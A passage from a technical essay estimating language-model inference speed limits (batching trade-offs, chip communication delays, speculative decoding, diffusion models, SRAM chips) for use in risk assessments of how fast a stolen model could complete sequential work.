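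Mixture-of-experts models partly avoid this limit because they send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion per token. The memory still has to hold all 46.7 billion, but a single copy's speed depends on the 12.9 billion used for each token.

### Spreading a model over more chips

A provider can raise the bound by dividing each layer among more chips, so each chip has less to read. But the chips then have to exchange results in every layer, and even a one-byte exchange takes time. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives a figure of 30 microseconds for a server of H100s running one of Nvidia's standard communication protocols.

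Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and its chips exchange results twice in each. The 160 exchanges then take 4.8 milliseconds per token. With 16-bit weights, and ignoring arithmetic, the speeds are:

| H100s | Reading weights, ms | Exchanging results, ms | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 | 0 | 24 |
| 2 | 20.9 | 4.8 | 39 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 100 |
| 32 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 164 |
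| 128 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 195 |
| no limit | 0 | 4.8 | 208 |

This is Amdahl's law again, with chips as the workers and the exchanges as the serial part. The first eight chips make the copy about four times faster, but adding another 120 less than doubles its speed. The table tends to overstate the speed of large groups of chips, which usually take longer to exchange results than small ones. But if engineers could cut each exchange to 3 microseconds, the ceiling would rise from 208 tokens per second to about 2,080.

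Epoch AI's full model of inference divides the time for one step into four components:

- Arithmetic time is how long the chips take to do the additions and multiplications.
- Memory time is how long they take to read data from memory.
- Network time is the amount of data each chip receives from the others, divided by its network bandwidth.
- Latency is the fixed delay in starting a calculation or an exchange, whatever its size.

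Some of these can overlap. For example, a chip can do arithmetic on one set of weights while it reads the next, so the model doesn't simply add up the four. The model then compares every way of dividing the work among chips and finds the fastest for each cost per token.

Fast services run few streams at once, so their chips send each other small messages. The delay in starting each message therefore matters much more than network bandwidth. Epoch AI calculates that without these delays, a provider could keep quadrupling a model's speed for each doubling of the cost per token.

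The model gives a rough rule that speed varies with the inverse square root of the number of parameters. A language model with 280 billion parameters runs about half as fast as one with 70 billion, rather than a quarter as fast, because the provider can spread the larger model over more chips. By the same rule, if developers match an old model's abilities with a quarter of the parameters, the new model runs about twice as fast on the same kind of chip.

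The other rule is that speed varies with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so memory that is eight times faster only doubles the speed. Nvidia's B200, the H100's successor, reads 8 TB per second, about 2.4 times as much as the H100. The rule implies that a copy would run about 34% faster on the B200, while the simple bound implies 140%. Epoch AI says the rules are far from exact, and the one about parameters is for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The rules also leave out speculative decoding, which can roughly double the speed at the same cost.

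### Ceilings for current and future hardware

Epoch AI's rules relate one speed to another but don't give a maximum. In the talk *Serving Intelligence*, Nvidia researcher Sankaralingam uses a model called LIMINAL to estimate the maximum. LIMINAL combines the number of chips, their arithmetic speed, their memory bandwidth and the delay in each exchange with the number of layers in a language model and the data and arithmetic each layer needs. Its predictions have differed from measured speeds on existing hardware by an average of 7.6%.

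The talk gives these speeds for a single user on chips with HBM3, the type of memory in the H100:

| Model | Parameters used per token, billions | Total parameters, billions | Tokens per second, 8 chips | Tokens per second, 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-405B | 402 | 402 | 80 | 780 |
| Llama3-70B | 68 | 68 | 381 | 2,100 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 15 | 399 | 1,300 | 3,800 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5 | 116 | 3,200 | 5,000 |

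For Llama3-405B on eight chips, the simple bound is close to LIMINAL's figure. LIMINAL's standard chip reads 4 TB per second, so eight read 32 TB per second. The weights take up about 405 GB at one byte per parameter, which gives a bound of 79 tokens per second. On 128 chips, the bound is about 1,260 tokens per second, but LIMINAL's figure is 780, mostly because chips spend time waiting for one another. GPT-OSS-120B requires reading so little data that using sixteen times as many chips makes it only 1.6 times faster.

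Llama4-Maverick is almost the same size as Llama3-405B but runs 16 times faster on eight chips, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. A speed assumption based on a large dense model could therefore be badly wrong for a model of the same size with a different design.

These ceilings assume well-tuned systems and very fast connections between chips. One of LIMINAL's calculations has each exchange take 200 nanoseconds, which is 150 times faster than Epoch AI's figure for an H100 server. The assumption about memory speed, however, is too pessimistic. A review of LIMINAL in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) objects that the standard chip is supposed to represent Nvidia's Blackwell generation but reads only 4 TB per second, while a B200 reads 8. At the higher speed, 128 chips would read Llama3-405B's weights in half the time, which would raise the model's ceiling from 780 to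 about 1,100 tokens per second if all other delays stayed the same.

With near-future hardware, such as memory stacked on the processor or chips the size of a silicon wafer, LIMINAL's speeds for each user are 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second, even with 128,000 tokens of context. Adding bandwidth helps a great deal at first, but after it has doubled or quadrupled, communication between chips takes up a growing share of each step. Sankaralingam thinks established technologies can easily reach 5,000 tokens per second, a speed that only GPT-OSS-120B reaches in the table. He thinks reaching 50,000 or 100,000 will take new algorithms as well as better hardware.

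If a developer estimated the time for a project's sequential thinking at 50 tokens per second, a copy running at 780 tokens per second would be about 16 times as fast. The 780 figure is for a very large dense model on a conventional type of memory, so the developer's estimate could be far off even without new inventions.

### Why speed costs copies

Providers rarely run a model that fast, because it wastes most of the chips' computing capacity. According to *Human-less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026), memory bandwidth limits a single stream from a 7-billion-parameter model to about 145 tokens per second on an A100, the H100's predecessor, but the chip's arithmetic units could handle roughly 10,000 tokens per second in total.

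Batching uses some of this spare capacity. The chips read a layer's weights once and apply them to the latest token of every stream in the batch, so they read no more weights for 50 streams than for one. But each stream has its own stored context, which the chips also have to read. As the batch grows, each step takes longer and every copy slows down. Eventually the stored contexts fill the memory and no more copies fit.

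*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, gives an example of 1,000 hypothetical chips running a model with 10 trillion parameters. The model takes up 5 TB at 4 bits per parameter. Each chip has 17.8 TB of memory and reads 720 TB per second, about 200 times as much as an H100.

To run as many copies as possible, the company puts the whole model on every chip. Dean sets aside 11 TB on each chip for stored context, enough for 440 streams averaging 20,000 tokens. The chip must read 16 TB at each step, so it completes 45 steps per second. In total, 440,000 copies run at 45 tokens per second each.

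To get fast copies instead, the company spreads the model over groups of ten chips and gives each group only ten streams. Each step reads 5.3 TB, nearly all of it weights, and the ten chips together read 7,200 TB per second. That leaves 1,000 copies, each running at about 1,350 tokens per second.

| | Many copies | Fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second for each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
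| Total tokens per second | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |
| Data read per token | 36 GB | 530 GB |

Each copy runs 30 times faster, but there are 440 times fewer copies, so total output falls by a factor of about 15. This loss occurs because fewer streams share each pass through the weights. Each token requires reading 36 GB when 440 streams share a pass, and about 15 times as much when ten do (last row of the table).

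Giving up 93% of the output can still be worthwhile. The 90-day software project includes 13.5 days of sequential thinking and 4.5 days of waiting. If those timings are based on 45 tokens per second, the 440,000 slow copies need 18 days to finish the project and the 1,000 fast ones need about 5. The slow copies finish the divisible work in seconds and then have nothing useful to do during the sequential part.

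Dean's figure of 1,350 tokens per second leaves out the time chips spend exchanging results. He assumes that the connections within each group of ten are good enough, and he doubts that communication would change the trade-off much. But his model has 250 layers, so two exchanges per layer would mean 500 per token. If each exchange took 1 microsecond, the speed would fall to about 810 tokens per second, and if each took 30 microseconds, it would fall to about 64, hardly better than the 45 the company gets from a single chip. The option of running a few very fast copies therefore depends on connections much faster than those of an H100 server.

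Measurements on real chips show a milder version of the same trade-off over a smaller range. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) gives results for MiniMax-M3, an open model, on four AMD chips. With 32 simultaneous requests, each stream produced a token every 22.1 milliseconds, or about 45 per second. With 128 requests, each stream slowed to about 20 tokens per second, while the output of each chip rose from 342 to 624 tokens per second. With the same software, a provider must trade the speed of each copy against the number of copies, but better software can improve both. At 32 requests, programmers had cut the time per token from 69.1 to 22.1 milliseconds on the same hardware, which tripled both the speed of each copy and the total output.

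Sankaralingam estimates that running a system 5 to 10% below its maximum speed makes it more than five times as efficient. An attacker with limited hardware would therefore probably accept slightly slower generation to run several times as many copies.

Providers do not always have a reason to offer that much speed. Lian and colleagues argue that today's services sacrifice total output so that people don't have to wait for text to appear, and that AI agents don't need this because nobody watches their output word by word. In their tests with long contexts, the strictest limit on how long a user waits for the first token cut total output by 60%, from 5,130 to 2,050 tokens per second. They would rather serve agents in whatever way produces the most tokens. That makes sense for a company with thousands of unrelated jobs, but it can be the wrong choice for a single project with a long sequential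 part, because by their formula the time to generate a long answer is roughly its number of tokens multiplied by the time per token.

### Processor clocks and thinking speed

People sometimes use a much simpler method to estimate how fast AI thinks. Neurons fire between 1 and 100 times per second, while a chip's clock ticks about a billion times per second, so they conclude that AI must think millions of times faster than people. If that were right, the sequential thinking in any project would take almost no time, and the only bottleneck that mattered would be waiting for outside events.

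Ege Erdil objects in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) that nothing useful happens in a single clock tick. On an A100, reading from even the nearest cache takes about 30 ticks. The basic operation of a language model is matrix multiplication, and the shortest possible one takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One large enough to use the chip well takes about 100 microseconds. A typical model has around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications, and all of them have to happen in order. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds to generate each token, which limits the model to 50 tokens per second.

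That limit assumes the chip is used efficiently. At 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, the same 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens per second at a much higher cost per token. LIMINAL's ceilings are similar. Erdil's 50 tokens per second is a reasonable figure for economical service on the chips of the time, not a physical maximum. His objection to the clock comparison doesn't depend on that figure, because even 5,000 tokens per second is 200,000 times slower than the clock.

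An engineer who works on inference hardware replied that people could build much faster machines if they ignored the cost. A chip could have a separate multiplier for each of a model's connections instead of reusing the same ones. For a model with 175 billion weights, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100, and the engineer estimated that it would run about a million times faster than the brain. Erdil answered that the speed of light would limit such a machine. A version matching the brain's scale, with 10^15 multipliers on one chip, would be more than a kilometre across, and a signal could cross it only about 300,000 times per second. The engineer would instead divide the machine into thousands of chips connected by optical links. Erdil pointed out that signals would still have to travel between the chips before the next token could begin. The engineer expected nobody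 to build this machine, because slower hardware shared by many users is worth more money.

Another reply compared the power density of a processor, roughly 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, with that of a brain, about 0.01. If engineers ever got the brain's computations to run on silicon, they would therefore have plenty of room to speed them up. This is a reason to expect faster AI eventually, but it isn't evidence about how quickly hardware can read a language model's weights from memory.

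Other commenters thought that 50 tokens per second was already fast. It amounts to about 18,000 lines of code per hour, at least a hundred times what a programmer can usually write. Erdil answered that speed means little without quality. GPT-4 takes longer per token than GPT-3.5 but does better on hard tasks, and a calculator is faster than either. He prefers to compare the total computation done by AI systems and people, and he notes that by one common estimate the brain does about as many operations per second as an H100.

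Total computation is the wrong measure for a sequential bottleneck, because many slow copies can add computation without making sequential steps faster. A bottleneck argument can avoid most of the dispute about brains. If a developer estimates a project's sequential thinking by timing a model, the speed multiple only compares the token rates of two models. The argument needs a comparison between people and AI only if the estimate is based on how long human experts take, and that comparison has to use tasks like those in the project. One commenter expected future AI systems to do most of a company founder's work 10 to 100 times faster than a person, except when waiting for other people. Erdil said he would probably agree with a claim of that size, but not because of clock speeds.

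The hardware engineer also estimated how little a millionfold speedup would help in designing an engine. In this example, the AI does a decade of design work in a day and produces 1,000 candidates. Manufacturing them in parallel takes a month, and testing them takes another. If the AI needs ten rounds to get a reliable engine, the project takes 20 months instead of a century, which is about 60 times faster. Another participant replied that a fast thinker would use the time to write better simulators and choose designs that are quick to test. With three rounds instead of ten, the engine would take six months.

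## Producing several tokens in one step

The speed limits worked out so far assume that each pass through a model's layers produces one token. A model that produced three tokens per pass would run up to three times faster on the same chips, because it would read its weights once for every three tokens instead of once for each. Speculative decoding produces several tokens per pass without changing what the model is likely to write. Diffusion language models also produce several tokens per pass, but they are different models and may have different abilities.

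### Speculative decoding

A model needs the text so far to compute the next token, but it doesn't need to have generated that text. If a faster method guesses the next four tokens, the model can check all four in a single pass, just as it processes a whole prompt at once. Checking takes little longer than generating one token, because generating a single stream of text leaves most of the chips' arithmetic capacity idle.

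Guessing tokens ahead helps only when one outcome is much likelier than the rest, as with copies that guess ahead in a project. This is common in text, where a small model can often finish a stock phrase or a routine line of code as well as a large one.

*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced the method at Google. The idea came from computer processors, which often start work before it is clear whether the program will need it. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) presented the same method, developed independently at DeepMind. Unlike earlier methods, this one also works when the model picks its tokens partly at random instead of always choosing the most likely one.

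Each round works like this:

1. A small, fast draft model generates γ tokens one after another. The software records q, the probability that the draft model gave each token.
2. The full model processes all the drafted tokens in one pass. This gives its own probability, p, for each drafted token, and its probabilities for the token that would come after them.
3. The software goes through the drafted tokens from left to right and accepts each with probability min(1, p/q). It always keeps a token that the full model considers at least as likely as the draft model did. If the full model considers it half as likely, the software keeps it half of the time.
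4. At the first rejection, the software discards that token and all the later ones. To choose a replacement, it subtracts q from p for every possible token, sets negative results to zero, scales the rest so that they add up to 1, and draws a token from these new probabilities.
5. If the software accepts the whole draft, it draws one more token from the full model's probabilities for the next position.

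A round therefore produces between 1 and γ + 1 tokens. Even if the full model rejects every drafted token, it needs no more passes than it would without drafting.

### Why the answers stay the same

Suppose the text so far is "The intruder opened the", and only three words can come next:

| Next word | Full model (p) | Draft model (q) | Drafted and accepted | Chosen as replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
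| door | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| file | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| window | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The draft model proposes "door" too often, so the software accepts it only 5 times in 7, which lowers its share from 0.7 to 0.5. The software always accepts the other two words when the draft model proposes them. In the remaining 20% of cases, it rejects "door" and picks a replacement. The positive part of p − q is 0.1 for "file" and 0.1 for "window", so each replaces "door" in half of these cases. The resulting probabilities match the full model's exactly.

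The same thing happens with any number of words and any draft model. The chance that the draft model proposes a particular token and the software accepts it is q × min(1, p/q), which equals min(p, q). Adding this up over all tokens gives the acceptance rate, α, so a rejection occurs with probability 1 − α. The positive part of p − q is p − min(p, q), and over all tokens it also adds up to 1 − α. Scaling it to add up to 1 means dividing by 1 − α, and a replacement happens only in a share 1 − α of cases, so the two factors cancel. Replacement therefore adds p − min(p, q) to the token's total:

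min(p, q) + p − min(p, q) = p

This holds at every position, whatever text came before, so it holds for whole answers. A poor draft model makes the system slower but cannot make its answers worse.

Chen and colleagues checked this on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. It solved 45.1% of a set of programming problems with ordinary decoding and 47.0% with speculative decoding, and its scores for summarising news articles were almost identical under the two methods. They describe speculative decoding as exact "within hardware numerics", because chips round their results slightly differently when they process several tokens together. The two methods can give different answers to the same question, but apart from the rounding, they draw those answers from the same distribution.

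Results from testing what a model can do still describe its answers after someone adds speculative decoding. Tests with a time limit are the exception, because a faster copy can do more before time runs out.

Some variants give up this guarantee to gain speed. Normally, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the token if p/q is at least that large. *Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes subtracting a tolerance from the random number when the full model is uncertain, so that more drafted tokens pass. The proof of the guarantee no longer applies, so a developer would have to test the altered system separately.

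### How many tokens a pass produces

Suppose the software accepts each drafted token with the same probability α, independently of the others. A pass always yields one token that the software draws from the full model's probabilities or from the replacement step. It yields a further token with probability α, another with probability α², and so on up to α^γ, since a drafted token counts only if the software has accepted all the earlier ones. The expected number is

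1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and γ = 4, this is about 3.36 tokens per pass. Drafting takes time too. If each drafted token takes a share d of the time for a full pass, a round takes 1 + γd passes' worth of time, so

speedup = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / ((1 − α)(1 + γd))

With d = 0.05, the round takes 1.2 times as long as an ordinary pass, and the speedup is 3.36 / 1.2, or about 2.8. For other acceptance rates and draft lengths, with d still at 0.05, the formula gives these speedups:

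| Drafted tokens (γ) | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.78 | 2.22 | 2.46 |
| 4 | 1.92 | 2.80 | 3.41 |
| 8 | 1.77 | 3.09 | 4.38 |
| 16 | 1.39 | 2.72 | 4.63 |

Longer drafts help only when the draft model is usually right, because rejecting one token means discarding all the drafted tokens after it. Even if drafting took no time, the speedup could never exceed 1/(1 − α), where α is the acceptance rate. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, that limit is 5.

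Leviathan and colleagues tested the formula on T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, serving one request at a time. The best draft model for translation was the smallest they tried, with 77 million parameters. It had an acceptance rate of 0.75 and made T5-XXL 3.4 times faster, close to the predicted 3.2. A draft model ten times larger had a higher acceptance rate, 0.82, but took 11% as long as a full pass of T5-XXL to produce each token. It made T5-XXL only 1.7 times faster, compared with a predicted 2.5. The formula predicts that even a table of which word tends to follow which, with an acceptance rate of about 0.2, would make the model 1.25 times faster.

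Chinchilla ran 1.9 to 2.5 times faster. The largest gain was on the programming problems, where its average time per token fell from 14.1 to 5.7 milliseconds, less than the chips would need to read its weights once. Chinchilla ran on 16 chips, but an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters was slower on 16 chips than on four because of the time the chips spent exchanging results. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a wide draft model with only eight layers, which needs few exchanges.

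Speculative decoding also means the chips running the full model exchange results less often, because they do so once per pass in each layer rather than once per token. In the earlier example, these exchanges limited a 70-billion-parameter model to 208 passes per second, however many H100s it ran on. Producing 2.8 tokens in the time of one pass would give about 580 tokens per second, if drafting stayed as fast relative to a full-model pass on so many chips.

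A speedup of 2.8 would defeat some bottleneck arguments. The earlier software project took 18 days even with unlimited copies, and 13.5 of those were sequential thinking. At k = 2.8, the sequential thinking takes 4.8 days and the whole project takes 9.3, within a 14-day deadline. But if the developer estimated the 13.5 days by timing a service that already uses speculative decoding, the estimate includes the speedup, and an attacker cannot gain it again.

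### Better drafts

Many newer methods replace the separate draft model with a small addition to the full model. The addition often guesses well for its size because it can use what the full model has already computed for the text so far. EAGLE-3 is a widely used method of this kind. Its predecessors trained the addition to imitate the full model's internal results. EAGLE-3 instead trains it to predict tokens directly, and to do so from its own earlier guesses, because it must build on them when drafting. *EAGLE-3* (2025) reports that these changes made decoding 1.4 times faster than EAGLE-2 with one request at a time, and that training the addition on more data kept increasing the speed.

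EAGLE-3 can also draft a tree instead of a single line of text. If two words are about equally likely to come next, the draft includes both, with a continuation for each, and the full model checks every branch in the same pass.

Other developers use multi-token prediction, which means training the model itself to predict further ahead. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model released in 2024, has an extra layer that guesses the token after next. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the guess was right 85 to 90% of the time and generation was 1.8 times faster. With γ = 1, the formula gives 1.85 to 1.9 tokens per pass, so drafting added little overhead. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that, with four drafting steps, the average accepted length was 2.76 tokens for GLM-5 and 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2. GLM-5's developers trained three prediction layers with shared parameters to give the model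 practice in guessing several tokens ahead.

*Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (Zeng and Zanette, 2026) presents DICE, an improved method that uses random numbers to choose which drafts to prepare. The software needs these numbers to decide whether to accept a token, but it can draw them before drafting begins. Suppose the draft model gives a token a probability of 0.5. If the random number is 0.1, the token passes as long as the full model gives it a probability of at least 0.05, so it makes sense to continue drafting from that token. If the number is 0.9, the full model must give the token at least 0.45, so it is wiser to prepare alternatives. DICE leaves the output distribution unchanged.

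They measured these speeds on Nvidia's H200 chips with one request at a time, on a mixture of tasks such as conversation, translation and maths:

| Model | Drafting method | Serving software | Ordinary decoding, tokens per second | With drafting | With drafting and DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | EAGLE-3 | Transformers | 10.8 | 35.4 (3.28×) | 41.6 (3.85×) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Multi-token prediction | SGLang | 136.3 | 299.8 (2.20×) | 320.3 (2.35×) |
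| Qwen3.8-27B | EAGLE-4 | SGLang | 127.1 | 405.2 (3.19×) | 451.9 (3.55×) |
| Nemotron-3.5-120B | EAGLE-4 | SGLang | 129.2 | 362.7 (2.81×) | 404.4 (3.13×) |
| Nemotron-3.5-120B | EAGLE-4 | vLLM | 207.8 | 444.2 (2.14×) | 485.2 (2.34×) |

The slowest system has the largest speedup. Nemotron also speeds up more in SGLang than in vLLM but still runs slower in SGLang, because vLLM's ordinary decoding was already much faster. A paper's reported speedup is therefore a poor guide to k unless its baseline speed matches the one the developer assumed.

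The same experiments show that a high acceptance rate can add little speed when drafting is slow. Llama-3.1-70B produced 7.2 tokens per pass with an 8-billion-parameter draft model and 5.4 with a 1-billion-parameter one, but it ran 1.6 times faster than ordinary decoding with the larger draft model and 2.1 times faster with the smaller one. Vicuna-33B produced 5.1 tokens per pass with a 7-billion-parameter draft model and was only 7% faster than ordinary decoding.

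DFlash speeds up drafting by using a small diffusion model to generate a whole block of tokens at once. On open Qwen3 models, *DFlash* (2026) reports an average speedup of 4.9 times when the model always output its most likely token and 4.1 times when its output was partly random. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) reports smaller speedups on one of these models, Qwen3-8B, of about 2.0 to 3.7 times for DFlash and 1.5 to 2.9 times for EAGLE-3.

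Another way to save drafting time is to prepare the next draft while the full model is still checking the current one. Since it isn't yet clear how many tokens will pass, the software prepares drafts for several possible outcomes. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that this made Llama-3.1-70B almost five times faster than ordinary decoding. When Zeng and Zanette ran the original software with random sampling, the speedup was 2.4 times, and the software had prepared for the right outcome about 60% of the time. DICE raised that share to 78% and the speedup to 2.7 times. The nearly fivefold speedup is therefore unreliable as a general figure, and two to four times is more typical of the methods in the table.

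### Large batches and unpredictable text

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle, so it helps less when a provider has already filled that capacity with other streams. In the example with α = 0.8 and γ = 4, the full model processes five positions to produce 3.36 tokens, so it does about 49% more arithmetic per token than in ordinary decoding.

The computation spent on rejected tokens hardly matters for a single stream. With 16-bit weights, checking one position takes only one operation per byte the chip reads, and an H100 can do roughly 300. A batch of 64 streams with one position each uses about a fifth of this capacity. If each stream has five positions to check, the batch needs 320 operations per byte, and arithmetic starts to slow the chip down. Beyond that point, rejected tokens use capacity that could have gone to useful ones.

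*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore advises against combining speculative decoding with large batches. This advice may be too strict for the newest methods. On Qwen3.8-27B, Zeng and Zanette's method was still faster than ordinary decoding with 64 requests, although its speedup fell from about 3.2 with one request to 1.19 with 64 in SGLang, and from about 2.7 to 1.28 in vLLM. Two competing methods, DFlash2 and DSpark, were slower than ordinary decoding at 64 requests.

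Many published speedups come from tests with one request at a time. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, criticise earlier tests for using research prototypes and unrealistically small batches. In their own tests on vLLM, a widely used serving program, checking by the full model took most of the time, and speedups fell well short of the theoretical maximum. On a real service, the batch size also changes from moment to moment. It depends on how quickly requests arrive and how the software schedules them (*An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, 2026).

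Small batches are often the relevant case for a bottleneck argument, though, because someone who has stolen a model and wants to finish a sequential step quickly can run a single stream. Speculative decoding also doesn't require retraining the model, since a smaller existing model can write the drafts. An attacker using a busy public service would probably get less of the speedup.

The gain also depends on the text and on how the model chooses tokens. The acceptance rate is the overlap between the two models' probabilities, which tends to be higher when the next token is obvious to both. Chinchilla gained more on code than on news summaries, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because code contains many common sequences. With its best draft model, T5-XXL translated 3.4 times faster when it always chose the most likely token, but 2.6 times faster when it sampled from its full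 probability distribution. In *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025), a model trained to guess up to eight extra tokens produced between about 1.5 and 5.2 tokens per pass, depending on the task and the number of guesses.

The text of a solution can be predictable even when the problem is difficult. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (2026) describes a method that produced about 7.3 tokens per pass on school maths problems and 8.6 on the 2026 AIME competition when the model always chose its most likely token. With random sampling, the figures were 6.5 and 6.9. These figures are not speedups, because they leave out the time each pass takes. But they are evidence that speculative decoding can still work when a model has to reason hard. Much of a long solution is copied expressions and routine algebra, which a drafter can predict even if it couldn't have found the solution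 itself.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with noise or an incomplete version of the text and improves many positions in each pass. Many image generators work this way. If the model can finish a 1,000-token answer in 100 passes, it needs a tenth as many passes as a model that writes one token at a time. It can't settle every position at once because the words have to fit together. The number of passes therefore depends on the text and on how the developer balances speed against quality.

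The exactness proof applies when a diffusion model only drafts tokens for a full model to check, as in DFlash, but not when the diffusion model writes the answer itself, because then there is no full model to match. Tests of an ordinary model don't establish what a diffusion model can do, even if the two have the same number of parameters, so a developer has to test both.

Token rates are also harder to compare. In speculative decoding, the full model computes each accepted token's probabilities from all the tokens before it, so the text contains as much sequential reasoning as it would at the slower speed. A diffusion model works on several tokens at once, and its extra passes may add little sequential depth, as *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* argued. A value of k based on its token rate could therefore overstate its advantage.

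Commercial versions are very fast. Inception, an American start-up, released Mercury Coder in 2025. In independent tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, its two versions ran at 1,109 and 737 tokens per second on H100s, according to Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues (2025), in *Mercury*. Google built a diffusion model too, and the programmer Willison (2025) saw it respond at 857 tokens per second. Inception's later models have had these speeds, in tokens per second:

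| Model | Inception's figure | Artificial Analysis' measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury 2 (February 2026) | 1,009 | 1,075 in June 2026, later 455 |
| Mercury 2.5 (2026) | 1,107 | 728 |
| Mercury 3 (October 2026) | 1,068 | none at launch |

The June measurement comes from MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), which ranks 87 models using Artificial Analysis' data. Mercury 2 was three times as fast as the runner-up. The lower measurements for Mercury 2 and Mercury 2.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Inception*. The firm now tests Mercury 2 only with prompts of 10,000 tokens, which may explain part of the drop, as may the load on Inception's servers. A risk assessment could therefore misstate Mercury 2's speed by a factor of more than two, depending on which test it uses.

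Artificial Analysis also gives models an intelligence score, which combines tests of professional work, coding, science and general knowledge. Mercury 2 scores 11 and Mercury 2.5 scores 12. The firm sometimes revises the tests, so scores from different months may not be comparable. Inception mostly compares its models with other companies' small, fast ones, which for Mercury 2 included Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* describes Mercury 2's quality as comparable to such models. These comparisons are weak evidence about whether diffusion models could replace the strongest models in a dangerous project.

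Mercury 3 is supposed to narrow the gap. It is more than 40 times larger than the first Mercury but runs at a similar speed, according to company figures reported in iXBT Live's *Inception представила Mercury 3*. Newer chips could explain some of this, and so could a design that uses only part of the model for each token. Inception also claims that Mercury 3 beats GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GLM-5.3 Flash at tasks that involve acting through software, while running four to eight times faster. TecnoAndroid's *Mercury 3, Inception promette un LLM fino a 8 volte più veloce* points out that all three rivals are light models built for quick responses and that the results are Inception's own. When the model came out, independent tests had not yet confirmed its speed or ability.

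Celeris, another new laboratory, released its diffusion model Celeris-1 in August 2026. The company claims that the model scores 75.9% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and generates output 24 times faster than GPT-5. Celeris also reports a median response time of 158 milliseconds, but a short answer can arrive that quickly even at a modest serial speed. Neither the response time nor the test score shows how fast Celeris-1 could work through a long chain of reasoning, or whether it would do so without a mistake.

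## Chips built for fast inference

Speculative decoding gets more tokens out of each pass through a model, and chip designers can also make each pass faster by changing where the model's weights are stored. GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, keep the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor. Cerebras and Groq, two American companies, designed processors that keep the weights in SRAM, which is memory on the processor chip itself. SRAM on these processors has far more bandwidth than HBM but far less capacity.

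### Memory on the processor chip

Moving data takes much more energy than calculating with it. According to Patel and Singh, fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation takes only a few. SRAM on the chip avoids that transfer, but it usually needs six transistors per bit, so little of it fits on a chip of normal size.

The table compares two GPUs with the Groq 3 chip and Cerebras' WSE-3. The figures for Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 GPU, come from Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera Rubin Platform* (2026), and the figures for the Groq 3 chip come from Nvidia.

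| Chip | Memory, GB | Bandwidth, TB per second | Time to read all of it, ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 (HBM) | 3.35 | 24 |
| Rubin | 288 (HBM) | 22 | 13 |
| Groq 3 | 0.5 (SRAM) | 150 | 0.003 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 (SRAM) | 21,000 | 0.002 |

A dense model that fills the memory needs at least the time in the last column to produce each token. This limits it to about 76 tokens per second on a Rubin GPU. The limit on Groq chips is 300,000 tokens per second, which is so high that other delays determine the actual speed.

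The drawback is the number of chips. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with 31 billion parameters takes up 31 GB and one with a trillion takes up 1,000 GB. Holding the weights alone requires:

| Chip | 31 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 13 |
| Rubin | 1 | 4 |
| Groq 3 | 62 | 2,000 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 1 | 23 |

Nvidia sells the Groq chips in racks of 256, so the larger model needs eight racks.

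Memory must hold each stream's stored context as well as the model. Llama 3 70B takes up 70 GB at 8 bits, and a single stream with 128,000 tokens of context adds 42.9 GB. A rack of Groq chips has 128 GB of SRAM, which fits the model and only one such stream. With 4,000 tokens of context each, about 44 streams would fit. The rack also has 12 TB of ordinary memory, but that is much slower. A provider that buys this hardware has therefore already given up running many copies in order to run some faster.

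Mixture-of-experts models lose part of their advantage on SRAM. Llama4-Maverick uses only 15 billion of its 399 billion parameters for each token, but holding all of them takes about 800 Groq chips. A dense model with 15 billion parameters would need 30.

### A whole wafer as one chip

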